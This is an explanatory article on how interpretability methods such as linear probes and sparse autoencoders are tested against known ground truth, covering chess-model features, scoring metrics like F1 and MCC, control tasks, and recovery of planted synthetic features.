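# Testing interpretability features against known ground truth

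## Features, their labels, and what it means to know the answer

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers often try to break the network's internal numbers down into features, which are parts that people can name, such as "plural noun", "text in French" or "a knight on f3". Several methods produce long lists of candidate features from a trained network, but for an ordinary language model nobody has the correct list to check them against. Researchers therefore also test the methods in settings where they know at least part of the answer beforehand. How much such a test can establish depends on what a feature is, how it gets its name, and which part of the answer the tester knows.

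### Activations, directions and probes

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. At each layer and position, it computes a vector of numbers called the activation. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small models on written records of chess games, with one character per token. Their activations have 512 entries. The models learned only to predict the next character and were never given a board or the rules.

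An activation is a point in a space of 512 dimensions, and much of the field works on the assumption that features are directions in that space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write an activation as a sum,

$$a = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$$

where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $x_i$ is the strength with which it is present. This is the linear representation hypothesis. Only the last step, from features to activation, has to be linear. The features themselves can be complicated functions of the input: whether a knight stands on f3 depends on the whole game so far.

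If a variable lies along a direction, a very simple classifier called a linear probe should be able to read it. For each of the 64 squares, Karvonen fitted a 512-by-13 matrix that turns an activation into probabilities for the square's 13 possible contents (empty, or one of twelve pieces). The best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for probes on networks with random weights. However, training a probe requires the correct answers, so it cannot find a variable that nobody thought to label.

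Researchers have not settled how far the linear representation hypothesis holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples. Some language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version is hard to refute because a result for one feature in one model does not carry over to other features or other models. Results also depend on which variable is tested. On a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for "black" and "white" discs reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, reached 99%. A tester who had tried only the colours might have concluded that the model did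 not represent the board linearly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

### More features than dimensions

A 512-dimensional space can hold at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are *almost* perpendicular, and their number grows exponentially with the dimension. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks use these directions to store more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. This causes interference, because when one feature is present, the activation also extends slightly along the directions of its neighbours. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, few are present together and the interference stays tolerable.

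"Toy Models of Superposition" demonstrated the effect in a tiny network that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

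Superposition would explain why single neurons (single entries of the vector) often respond to several unrelated things. It remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, because such neurons can also arise in networks with enough room for every feature.

Researchers also have no agreed definition of a feature, so anyone who refers to a network's "true features" is assuming that a correct definition exists. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the third but did not commit to it.

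### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few directions from a long hidden list, one can try to work backwards to the list. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a dictionary of directions. In the notation of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, its encoder computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(a - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big).$$

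The vector $f$ has one number for each dictionary entry. The matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and the offsets $b$ are learned, and the ReLU function replaces every negative number with zero, so most entries can be switched off. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

$$\hat{a} = W_{\mathrm{dec}} f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a direction. An SAE feature is one such column together with the encoder's rule for when it is active. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

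$$\mathcal{L} = \|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1.$$

The first term is the error of the rebuilt activation. The second is the sum of the active features' strengths, weighted by the constant $\lambda$. Ideally the penalty would be on L0, the number of active features, but gradient-based training can't minimise a count directly because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Designers usually hold the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ to length one. Otherwise training could shrink every number in $f$, stretch the columns to compensate, and lower the penalty without using fewer features. Some variants drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries of $f$.

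No term in this loss compares the dictionary with a true list of features. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, and quite different dictionaries can achieve that. Barez and colleagues report that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features.

### Where a label comes from

An SAE feature has no label when training ends. To label it, a researcher collects the inputs on which it is most active and looks for what they share. *DECODE* (2026) reports that typical dictionaries hold between 16,384 and 262,144 features. That is too many to label by hand, so researchers usually use a language model.

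*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a fairly careful procedure to label features and test the labels. A language model receives up to ten of a feature's strongest examples, plus five from each quarter of its range of activity, and writes a one-sentence description. The weaker examples matter because a feature that is most active on legal contracts may also be weakly active on much other text, which the top ten examples alone would not show. A different model then receives only the description and some new excerpts, and predicts where the feature is active. Some excerpts are deliberately difficult because the feature is inactive in them but another feature with a similar direction is active.

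In their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) call a feature description a hypothesis about the feature's behaviour. The description can fail in ways that the top examples do not reveal, and one such failure is absorption. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short", but the SAE can reduce its sparsity penalty by adding some of the S-direction to the "short" entry and leaving the general feature off. Every top example of the general feature still starts with S, so its label looks correct even though the feature does not activate on "short".

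High scores for labels also don't show that an SAE has found a model's real features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) constrained either the directions or the activity patterns of SAEs to random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

### A knight on f3, or the text "Nf3"

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, trained SAEs on one of the chess models. They identified a feature that detects a knight on f3 belonging to the player about to move. Chess notation records a knight moving to that square as "Nf3", so a feature labelled "knight on f3" might track the piece on the board or only the earlier appearance of those characters in the text. The second possibility is plausible because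 the researchers also found that many of their SAE features reflect surface properties such as the presence of certain tokens.

The crudest form of the rival explanation fails at once. The model reads single characters, so there is no "Nf3" token for a feature to detect, only an "N", an "f" and a "3". Moreover, Karvonen and colleagues took activations only at the character just before White's move, by which time Black has replied. But a network can carry forward the information that "Nf3" appeared a while ago, and this would be enough to mimic a board feature in most games. To separate the two accounts, a tester needs positions where they disagree:

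| Moves so far (White to play) | White knight on f3 | "Nf3" in the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 | yes | yes |
| 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nf6 3.Nxe5 d6 | no | yes |
| 1.d4 d5 2.Nd2 Nf6 3.Ndf3 e6 | yes | no |
| 1.e4 e5 2.Nc3 Nf6 | no | no |

In the game that continues 3.Nxe5, the knight has left f3 to capture a pawn, but "Nf3" is still in the game record. In the game with 3.Ndf3, a knight is on f3, but the move is written "Ndf3" because either of White's knights could have gone there. A feature that responds to the board should be active only in the second game, and one that responds to the text "Nf3" only in the first. Nf3 is one of the most common moves in chess, so a list of top examples will consist mostly of games like the one with 2…Nc6, where both explanations fit.

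The test is possible because a program can replay any game and compute the board. The tester can collect thousands of difficult positions and count the feature's errors, but this rules out only the rival explanations of the feature that somebody has thought of and found positions to test.

### Three kinds of ground truth

Replaying a game shows the true board, but not the true list of the network's features. In this literature, "ground truth" can refer to either, or to something else.

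*Planted directions* provide ground truth about the representation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate 16,384 directions in a 768-dimensional space, let a random process choose which are present and how strongly, and add them up. The SAE receives only the sums. If its dictionary lacks a planted direction, it has missed a real feature, because the planted directions are the features of these activations. The weakness is that the activations are constructed to satisfy the linear representation hypothesis. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore present their benchmark as a lower bound, since an SAE that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on a real language model.

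*Computed states* are ground truth about the input. For chess, Karvonen and colleagues define 768 yes-or-no variables, one for each of twelve pieces on each of 64 squares. The answers are exact, but they describe the board rather than the network. The network may ignore some of these variables or store them in other terms, as the Othello model did with "mine" and "yours". So if no SAE feature matches "white knight on f3", the SAE may have failed, or the network may have no such feature. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but it could be spread over several features that each stand for a common arrangement of pieces. Karvonen and colleagues also concede that their list reflects their own preconceptions about chess.

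*Human annotation* provides a ground truth set by convention. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched SAE features from vision models to annotated concepts, then checked the matches by altering particular attributes. In text, the annotations might be parts of speech. Whether "running" in "running water" is a verb or an adjective depends on the annotation scheme, and nothing in a network's training ties the network to a particular scheme.

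Only planting the features, then, determines what they are. A chessboard or an annotated corpus supplies a list of things that features might represent. The list may contain variables that the network doesn't use, and it will omit any feature for which people have no concept. Elhage and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures, which might rely on some chemical regularity that no chemist has yet described.

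### Four claims in one sentence

The statement that an SAE "found a knight-on-f3 feature" can include up to four separate claims, which Lamsiyah and colleagues call recoverability, semantic interpretability, mechanistic faithfulness and behavioural utility.

Recovery means that the SAE feature matches one of the directions that actually make up the activations. Researchers can check this directly when they have planted the features, but the evidence from a trained network is always indirect.

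A feature labelled "knight on f3" is labelled correctly if it is active when a knight stands on f3 and inactive otherwise. Computed states and annotations are suited to checking this, but planted features are not, because a random direction has no meaning for a label to describe.

A further claim is that the model uses the feature. A feature can match the board without being used, because a network can carry information that none of its later layers use. To test this claim, the tester has to alter the activation as if the knight were gone and check whether the model stops proposing moves with it. Purely synthetic activations cannot support this test, because there is no downstream model whose output could change. Even a successful edit leaves some doubt, since it may work through a pathway that the unedited network never uses.

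How useful a feature is depends on the task and the alternatives. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the example of features that track a text's language. One retrieval system removes them so that a search can match documents across languages, while researchers who want a model to answer in a chosen language try to strengthen them. In a benchmark of the second task, directions computed straight from the activations scored 84.5, while directions built from SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not be the cause of the gap, but the result shows that a meaningful feature isn't always the best tool for a task. Conversely, a feature can steer a model effectively even when the explanation of how it works is wrong.

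## How to score a match between a feature and a known variable

To check whether a feature stands for "a knight on f3", testers count the positions where the feature is active but no knight is on f3, and those where a knight is on f3 but the feature is inactive. They combine these error counts into a score. Besides the feature itself, the score depends on the threshold for counting the feature as active, the test data and how the tester paired features with variables. Any of these three choices can make a poor match look good.

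### Precision, recall and F1

An SAE feature has a strength, while a known variable such as "a knight stands on f3" is either true or false. To compare them, the tester sets a threshold and treats the feature as on whenever its strength exceeds it. True positives (TP) are the tokens that have the property and turn the feature on. False positives (FP) turn it on without having the property, and false negatives (FN) have the property but leave the feature off. Precision is the share of the feature's activity that is correct, and recall is the share of the property's occurrences that the feature catches:

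$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and can never be more than twice the smaller one. It simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

Suppose 200 of 10,000 tokens have the property. The feature is on for 250 tokens, and 150 of those have the property. That makes 150 true positives, 100 false positives and 50 false negatives. Precision is 150/250 = 0.60, recall is 150/200 = 0.75, and F1 is 300/450 = 0.67.

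The formula leaves out the other 9,700 tokens, where the property is absent and the feature is off. If it included them, they would dominate the score when the property is rare. The feature in the example has an accuracy of 98.5%, but a feature that never turned on would reach 98%. AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, has the same problem. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained supervised probes to detect planted features, the probes averaged 0.9998 on accuracy and 0.9999 on AUC, but only 0.974 on F1.

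The simplest threshold is zero, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use. However, interference from other features can make a feature slightly active on unrelated inputs. Karvonen and colleagues therefore set the threshold as a fraction of the feature's maximum strength, try every tenth from 0 to 0.9, and keep the best. The best value is usually between 0 and 0.2. Raising the threshold can lower recall but never raise it, and it usually raises precision. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that SAEs trained to a higher L0 had better recall and worse precision, so comparing two SAEs with different L0 partly measures the effect of L0.

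### Why the base rate matters

A feature that is always on has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate $b$, the share of tokens with the property, so its F1 is $2b/(1+b)$. For a property found on half of tokens, this is 0.67, the same score as the feature in the example. At a base rate of 10% it is 0.18, and at 2% it is 0.04. Testers need to report the base rate next to the score, because an F1 of 0.67 is a good result when the base rate is 2% but no better than an always-on feature would get when it is 50%.

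Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that if a detector carries no information, the threshold that maximises its expected F1 leaves it always on. They also show that when F1 scores are averaged over variables, perfecting the detector for a rare variable can raise the average more than perfecting the detector for a common one. For two variables with base rates of 0.5 and 0.1, always-on detectors have an average F1 of 0.42. Making the rare variable's detector perfect raises the average to 0.84, while making the common variable's detector perfect raises it only to 0.59. The same effect occurs in coverage, which is the average of the best F1 scores over a list of variables.

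The base rate also depends partly on which tokens the tester includes. Suppose the tester takes the 200 tokens with the property and adds only 200 random tokens without it. The feature in the example is wrongly on for about 1% of tokens without the property, so it makes about two false positives instead of 100. Its precision rises to 0.99 and its F1 to 0.85, though the feature is the same.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers. Its F1 was above 0.95, but when they counted its activations directly, paper titles accounted for less than half of them. The rest were on section titles, which are so rare that a random sample of other text would include very few.

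### Judging a label by precision alone

Researchers who check a label against a feature's strongest examples measure only precision. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the problem with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is on for the dogs and the cat. The label "animal" fits every picture that turns it on, and so does the correct label, "pet". Only recall separates them, because the neuron is off for half of the animals. (Oikarinen and colleagues use the two words the other way round, since they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity.)

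They then tested 18 metrics on deliberately damaged labels. In one test they randomly deleted half of a concept's positive labels, and in the other they added random false ones until the number of positive labels had doubled. A usable metric's score should fall in both tests. Only five metrics passed reliably: F1, intersection over union (which ranks matches in the same order as F1), the area under the precision-recall curve, cosine similarity and ordinary correlation. Accuracy and ROC AUC failed, mainly because they handle rare concepts badly.

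Correlation picked out the right label somewhat better than F1 for neurons whose function was known, scoring 0.88 against 0.81, where 1 is perfect. This is probably because F1 uses a threshold, which discards information about how strongly a neuron activates. The advantage of F1 is that it can be broken down into precision and recall, which reveal different faults.

### Picking the best of thousands

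A tester usually searches a dictionary of thousands of features for the one with the highest F1, and the search itself inflates the score. For example, if 16,384 meaningless features are each on for 20 random tokens in a sample of 1,000, and a property holds for 20 tokens of the same sample, the average feature has an F1 of 0.02. But the best feature will almost certainly match at least four of the property's 20 tokens, which gives it an F1 of 0.20 or more. On new text, its expected score drops back to 0.02. With 10,000 tokens in the same proportions, the best feature would probably stay below 0.1, so the inflation is greatest for rare properties in small samples. Choosing the threshold on the same data inflates the score further, an effect that Lipton and colleagues call a winner's curse.

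The remedy is to choose matches on one part of the data and score them on another. Karvonen and colleagues select features on 1,000 games and test them on 1,000 others for their board reconstruction score. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses 60% of the data to train the SAE, 20% to assign each feature a concept, and 20% to test the assignment. The split also has to keep related examples together. *ESSI* (2026), a method for finding concepts in the SAE features of image models, keeps all patches of an image on the same side of the split. The chess equivalent is to split by game, since positions one move apart have most pieces on the same squares.

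Features can also be tested statistically against decoys. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) does this for features that might track whether a film review is positive. Each feature gets a decoy, and the decoys are correlated with one another in the same way as the real features but have no link of their own to the labels. The method then fits a classifier to both sets, and a feature passes only if its weight exceeds its decoy's by a margin chosen to keep the expected share of false discoveries below 10%. Of the 512 most active features in a small language model's SAE, 129 passed.

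A feature can fail because the sample was small or because another feature carries the same information, so Enkhbayar goes too far in concluding that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The guarantee also assumes that the features' strengths follow a bell curve, which is doubtful because most of the values are zero.

Testing on held-out data guards against matches that are flukes of one sample, but it doesn't remove the advantage of a large dictionary. A random direction that happens to lie partly along a concept's direction will still do so on new text. Korznikov and colleagues searched their SAEs with random directions, which had 73,728 entries, for the feature that best predicted each of several concepts, such as a reviewer's sentiment or a text's language. They then used that feature alone to classify texts. At one sparsity level, the random-direction SAE reached an accuracy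 of 0.70, the same as a fully trained one and above the 0.50 expected from guessing. The fair comparison for a trained dictionary is therefore a random one of the same size, scored by the same search.

### Comparing directions

A tester who planted the features can check whether an SAE feature's direction matches the planted one, as well as whether the feature is active at the right times. The usual measure of how well directions match is cosine similarity, which for vectors of length one is their dot product. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

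The remaining question is which SAE feature to compare with which planted one. Take three planted features at right angles to each other, and a dictionary of three SAE features. SAE feature A lies halfway between the first two planted features, while B and C are near-copies of the third:

| Cosine similarity | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted 1 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Planted 2 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
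| Planted 3 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Nearest-neighbour matching, which Korznikov and colleagues use, pairs each planted feature with its closest SAE feature. The scores are 0.71, 0.71 and 0.99, with an average of 0.80. However, A is the closest match for both planted features 1 and 2, so it counts twice and B is ignored. One-to-one matching allows each SAE feature only one partner, and the Hungarian algorithm is a standard way to find the pairing with the highest total score. Here it pairs 1 with A, 2 with B and 3 with C, which lowers the average to (0.71 + 0.20 + 0.99)/3 = 0.63. The low score for planted feature 2 shows that the dictionary has no separate entry for it.

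The second average is the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso define it as

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)} \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{matched}} |w_j \cdot d_i|,$$

where $d_i$ are the $N$ planted directions and $w_j$ the $L$ directions in the dictionary. They add a uniqueness score: find the closest planted feature for every SAE feature, count the different ones, and divide by $L$. In the example, B and C both point to planted feature 3, so uniqueness is 2/3.

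MCC divides by $\min(L,N)$, the smaller of the number of dictionary entries and the number of planted features, so it doesn't penalize a dictionary for being too small to cover every feature. In the benchmark, the SAEs have 4,096 entries and there are 16,384 planted features. An SAE whose entries exactly matched 4,096 of those features would have an MCC of 1 while missing the other three quarters. MCC therefore measures how closely the entries match planted features, and the tester has to report recovery, the share of planted features found, separately.

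Cosine similarity also has a kind of base rate, because in a long list of directions some will lie close to any given one by chance. In this benchmark, which has 768 dimensions, a planted feature's nearest neighbour among the other planted features has a similarity of about 0.15 on average. Korznikov and colleagues use 100 dimensions and 3,200 planted features, and a rough calculation gives the best chance match in that setting a similarity of about a third.

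A feature's direction and the timing of its activations can match a known variable to different degrees. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports both, using MCC to score the dictionary's directions and F1 to score whether the encoder activates the right features at the right times. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strength of the planted features more variable, MCC rose and F1 fell for every type of SAE. Their explanation is that strong appearances make a direction easier to learn, while weak ones get lost in the interference. For variables taken from a chessboard or a corpus, only timing can be compared, because nobody planted a direction.

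### When features and concepts do not line up

All of these scores assume that one feature should correspond to one variable. If it doesn't, quite different situations can produce the same number:

| Detector | Base rate | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The feature from the first example | 2% | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Always on | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| On for half of the concept's occurrences and nothing else | any | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
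| On for the concept and for an unrelated, equally common one | any | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The third row shows what happens when a dictionary splits a concept. Chanin gives the example of "is the letter L", which a model might represent as "capital L" or "lowercase l". If the two are equally common, a feature that detects one of them perfectly scores only 0.67 against the whole concept. With five equal parts, the best single feature scores 0.33, so searching for one matching feature would give a poor result even though the five together identify the concept without error. Feature absorption, in which a specific feature fires instead of a general one in some cases, also lowers the general feature's recall but not its precision.

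High recall with low precision, as in the last row, suggests that a feature covers too much. It may respond to two unrelated things, or to one broader concept that the tester did not have in mind. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that was on for every passive verb, but also for neighbouring prepositions and some past participles. The score doesn't show whether this neuron is a flawed detector of passives or a good detector of something grammarians have no name for. MCC penalizes a merged feature more heavily. Feature A in the matrix has a similarity of 0.71 to each of the two planted features, but MCC counts its match with only one of them.

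A feature that tracks something correlated with the variable, rather than the variable itself, can be hard to catch because its precision and recall can both be high. Gurnee and colleagues consider a test for "is a politician". If the test data contain only the names of politicians and other people, a feature for political content will pass. If the data contain only politicians' names and random words, a feature for people's names will pass. The researchers ran into this problem with neurons that seemed to detect athletes in particular sports. The neurons turned out to respond to almost any word about the sport, except for the hockey neuron, which seemed to be about Canada. The remedy is to include examples that separate the possible explanations, which for the politician test means both the names of other people and political words that aren't names.

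### Probes that use a few features

When a concept is split across several features, a tester can score them together with a k-sparse probe, a linear classifier that uses at most $k$ features. Finding the best $k$ among thousands takes too much computation in general, so testers usually rank the features by how much their average strength differs between examples with and without the concept. They then keep the top $k$, fit a logistic regression on those, and score it on held-out data. Gurnee and colleagues, who applied the method to neurons, also used an exact algorithm for small $k$.

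The change in score as $k$ increases shows how the concept is represented. If one feature does as well as twenty, the concept has its own feature, whereas a steep climb over the first few means it is spread across several. *ESSI* reports the smallest $k$, up to 64, at which the probe reaches 95% of the held-out accuracy of a probe on all features. Because this method uses the held-out data to choose $k$, an unbiased final score would need a third set of data.

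A steep climb can have several explanations. The features may be parts of a union, such as footballers and tennis players within "athlete". They may be conditions that must all hold, as when "living female soccer player" needs one feature each for being alive, being female and playing soccer. Or each feature may respond to many unrelated things and be informative only when added to the others. Gurnee and colleagues found this for "social security": three neurons in one layer each responded to the phrase and to many other things, but their sum separated it almost perfectly from every other word pair they observed. Checking which features are active together can identify a union, because only one part is active at a time, but it can't distinguish the other two cases from each other.

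### Has the probe learned the task by itself?

A classifier that applies a threshold to a single feature has almost nothing to learn. A probe that combines many features, or reads the whole activation, has many adjustable weights, and a good score may be due more to those weights than to the network. To check for this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) pairs the real task, such as labelling each word with one of 45 parts of speech, with a control task that uses the same set of labels. In the control task, each distinct word gets a random label that stays the same throughout the corpus, so "dog" might always be an adverb. No network would have learned this assignment from text, so the probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

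On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe labelled 97.2% of words correctly on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, which uses random labels. Its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real task but 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5. This probe could have memorised most of the real labels rather than read them from ELMo's representations. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

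The check can also reverse a comparison between a network's layers. Linear probes for part of speech were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify the word itself more easily from the first layer, and can often guess the part of speech from the word.

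That explanation also reveals a weakness in the method, since control accuracy depends on how easily a probe can read word identity from the activation as well as on the probe's capacity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) similarly questions the assumption that random labels guarantee that control accuracy comes entirely from the probe. Its probing method, which prompts the model instead of training a separate classifier, scored 74.48% on a control task. That score made it look like the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

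A control task works best when it targets the specific shortcut the tester suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting a state from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

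A probe that reads political content instead of "is a politician" will have high selectivity, because it will do well on the real labels and badly on random ones. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore goes a little too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property.

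## Recovering features that were planted in synthetic activations

When experimenters plant the features themselves, they can check an SAE's dictionary against the complete list of true features. SAEs often do badly on this test even when they reconstruct the activations well.

### How to generate the activations

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso start with $N$ planted directions $d_i$, which are random vectors of length one. For each activation, a random draw decides which features are present, setting $z_i$ to 1 with probability $p_i$ and to 0 otherwise. A second draw gives each present feature a strength,

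$$c_i = z_i \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\mu_i + \sigma_i \epsilon_i),$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is standard normal noise, so the strengths scatter around $\mu_i$ and never fall below zero. The activation is the sum of the directions at those strengths, plus a constant offset:

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i d_i + b.$$

The SAE receives only $a$. The experimenters keep $z$ and $c$ for scoring.

The features in this simple version are independent, but in real text, words like "dog" and "leash" tend to appear together. To imitate this, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give each feature a normally distributed score for every activation and count the feature as present when the score passes a threshold. A threshold of 0.25 makes a feature present in 40% of activations, and a threshold of 3.29 in 0.05%. Each score combines noise specific to that feature with a weighted sum of 25 random factors shared by all the features,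 so two features with similar weights tend to pass their thresholds together.

Some concepts also imply others. A golden retriever is always a dog, so the generator sets the strength of a child feature ("golden retriever") to zero whenever its parent ("dog") is absent. This alone would make child features rarer than intended, so the generator draws them more often. If a child should appear in 2% of activations and its parent appears in 10%, the generator draws the child with a probability of 20%. Siblings can exclude each other, as "dog" and "bird" do for a single animal. The probabilities $p_i$ fall steadily from the first feature to the last, roughly as word frequencies do, so that a few features are common and most are rare.

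Statisticians had long used simpler generators of this kind. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), in a research report for the company Conjecture, applied the test to sparse autoencoders. They planted twice as many features as dimensions, with correlations and unequal frequencies, and were slightly surprised to find that an autoencoder with a simple sparsity penalty recovered nearly all of them. The penalty's strength had to fall within a range spanning almost a factor of ten. When it was too weak, the autoencoder reconstructed the activations accurately but learned the wrong directions.

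### A test with every setting matched

Korznikov and colleagues made the problem much larger but favored the SAEs by matching their settings to the data. They planted 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time, and gave each SAE 3,200 dictionary entries and a target L0 of 20. They counted a planted feature as recovered if some SAE feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

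The four SAE designs in the comparison differ mainly in how they limit the number of active features. TopK keeps the 20 largest for every activation, while BatchTopK keeps 20 per activation on average, so some activations can have more than others. JumpReLU gives each SAE feature its own learned threshold. In Matryoshka SAEs, the first part of the dictionary must also rebuild the activations by itself.

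When all the planted features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none. Yet these three still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, where 100% is a perfect reconstruction and 0% is no better than always predicting the average. That figure alone would have given a researcher little reason to suspect that nearly every direction was wrong.

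In a second version, the frequencies of the planted features were long-tailed, ranging from about once in 16 activations to about once in 300,000. All four designs now explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the planted features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

An SAE can miss the rarer half of the features and lose hardly any reconstruction accuracy, because those features are almost never present. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features supply about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% supply almost 99%. Training therefore provides very little pressure to find the rarer features.

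### Is the space too crowded?

One objection is that 100 dimensions are too few for any method to decode these activations, in which case the SAEs' failure would not be evidence about SAEs. In sparse recovery theory, the number of dimensions needed to identify which $k$ of $n$ known directions make up a vector grows in proportion to $k \ln(n/k)$. For $k = 20$ and $n = 3{,}200$, this quantity is about 101, and standard decoding methods usually need more dimensions than that by some constant factor.

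TopK's 99.9% refutes this objection for directions, because it shows that the activations contain enough information to identify the planted dictionary. This is possible even if individual activations are hard to decode, since training averages over many of them. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK succeeded because its hard limit leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. They did not test this separately, and the limit does not match the data exactly, because the number of features present varies between roughly 11 and 29.

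The objection still partly applies to activity, meaning which features are present in a given activation. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats alignment of directions and recovery of strengths as separate tests, and Korznikov and colleagues scored only the directions. In the long-tailed version, TopK explained only 71% of the variance, even though it had found the directions behind nearly all the activity, assuming it recovered the most common ones. Its encoder was probably wrong quite often about which features were present.

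A less crowded experiment separates the two problems better. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) planted between 3,072 and 12,288 independent features in 768 dimensions, with about 60 present at a time. This puts $k \ln(n/k)$ between 236 and 319, well under half the number of dimensions, but SAEs still failed when more features were planted. With equal frequencies, TopK's average cosine similarity to the planted features was 0.98 for 3,072 features and 0.18 for 12,288, which is little better than chance. So TopK's success in the smaller space did not hold in general, and Korznikov and colleagues found no such advantage for it on activations from a real language model.

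Choi and colleagues then replaced the encoder's single pass with a small optimisation problem, solved for each activation, to find the sparse combination of dictionary directions that best rebuilds it. Their method, ConSDL, alternates this step with updates to the dictionary, with a penalty on directions that are both similar and active together. ConSDL recovered the dictionary and the strengths almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including those with long-tailed frequencies, which shows that the activations contained the information the SAEs had failed to extract.

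Even an SAE with the right dictionary can have a poor encoder. In the 3,072-feature setting, an SAE with a plain ReLU encoder learned directions with an average similarity of 0.98 to the true ones, but its feature strengths had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true strengths. When Choi and colleagues kept its dictionary and recomputed the strengths by optimisation, the correlation rose to 0.975 and the explained variance rose from 66% to 89%. Recomputing the strengths made almost no difference for SAEs whose dictionaries were wrong.

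A major limitation of these results is that the planted features in both studies were independent of one another. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic correlations between features would only make recovering them harder.

### A benchmark with correlation and hierarchy

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, SynthSAEBench, adds those correlations. It has 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions. Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 family trees, and on average 34 features are present at once. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 entries because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that SAEs for language models are always smaller than the true list of features.

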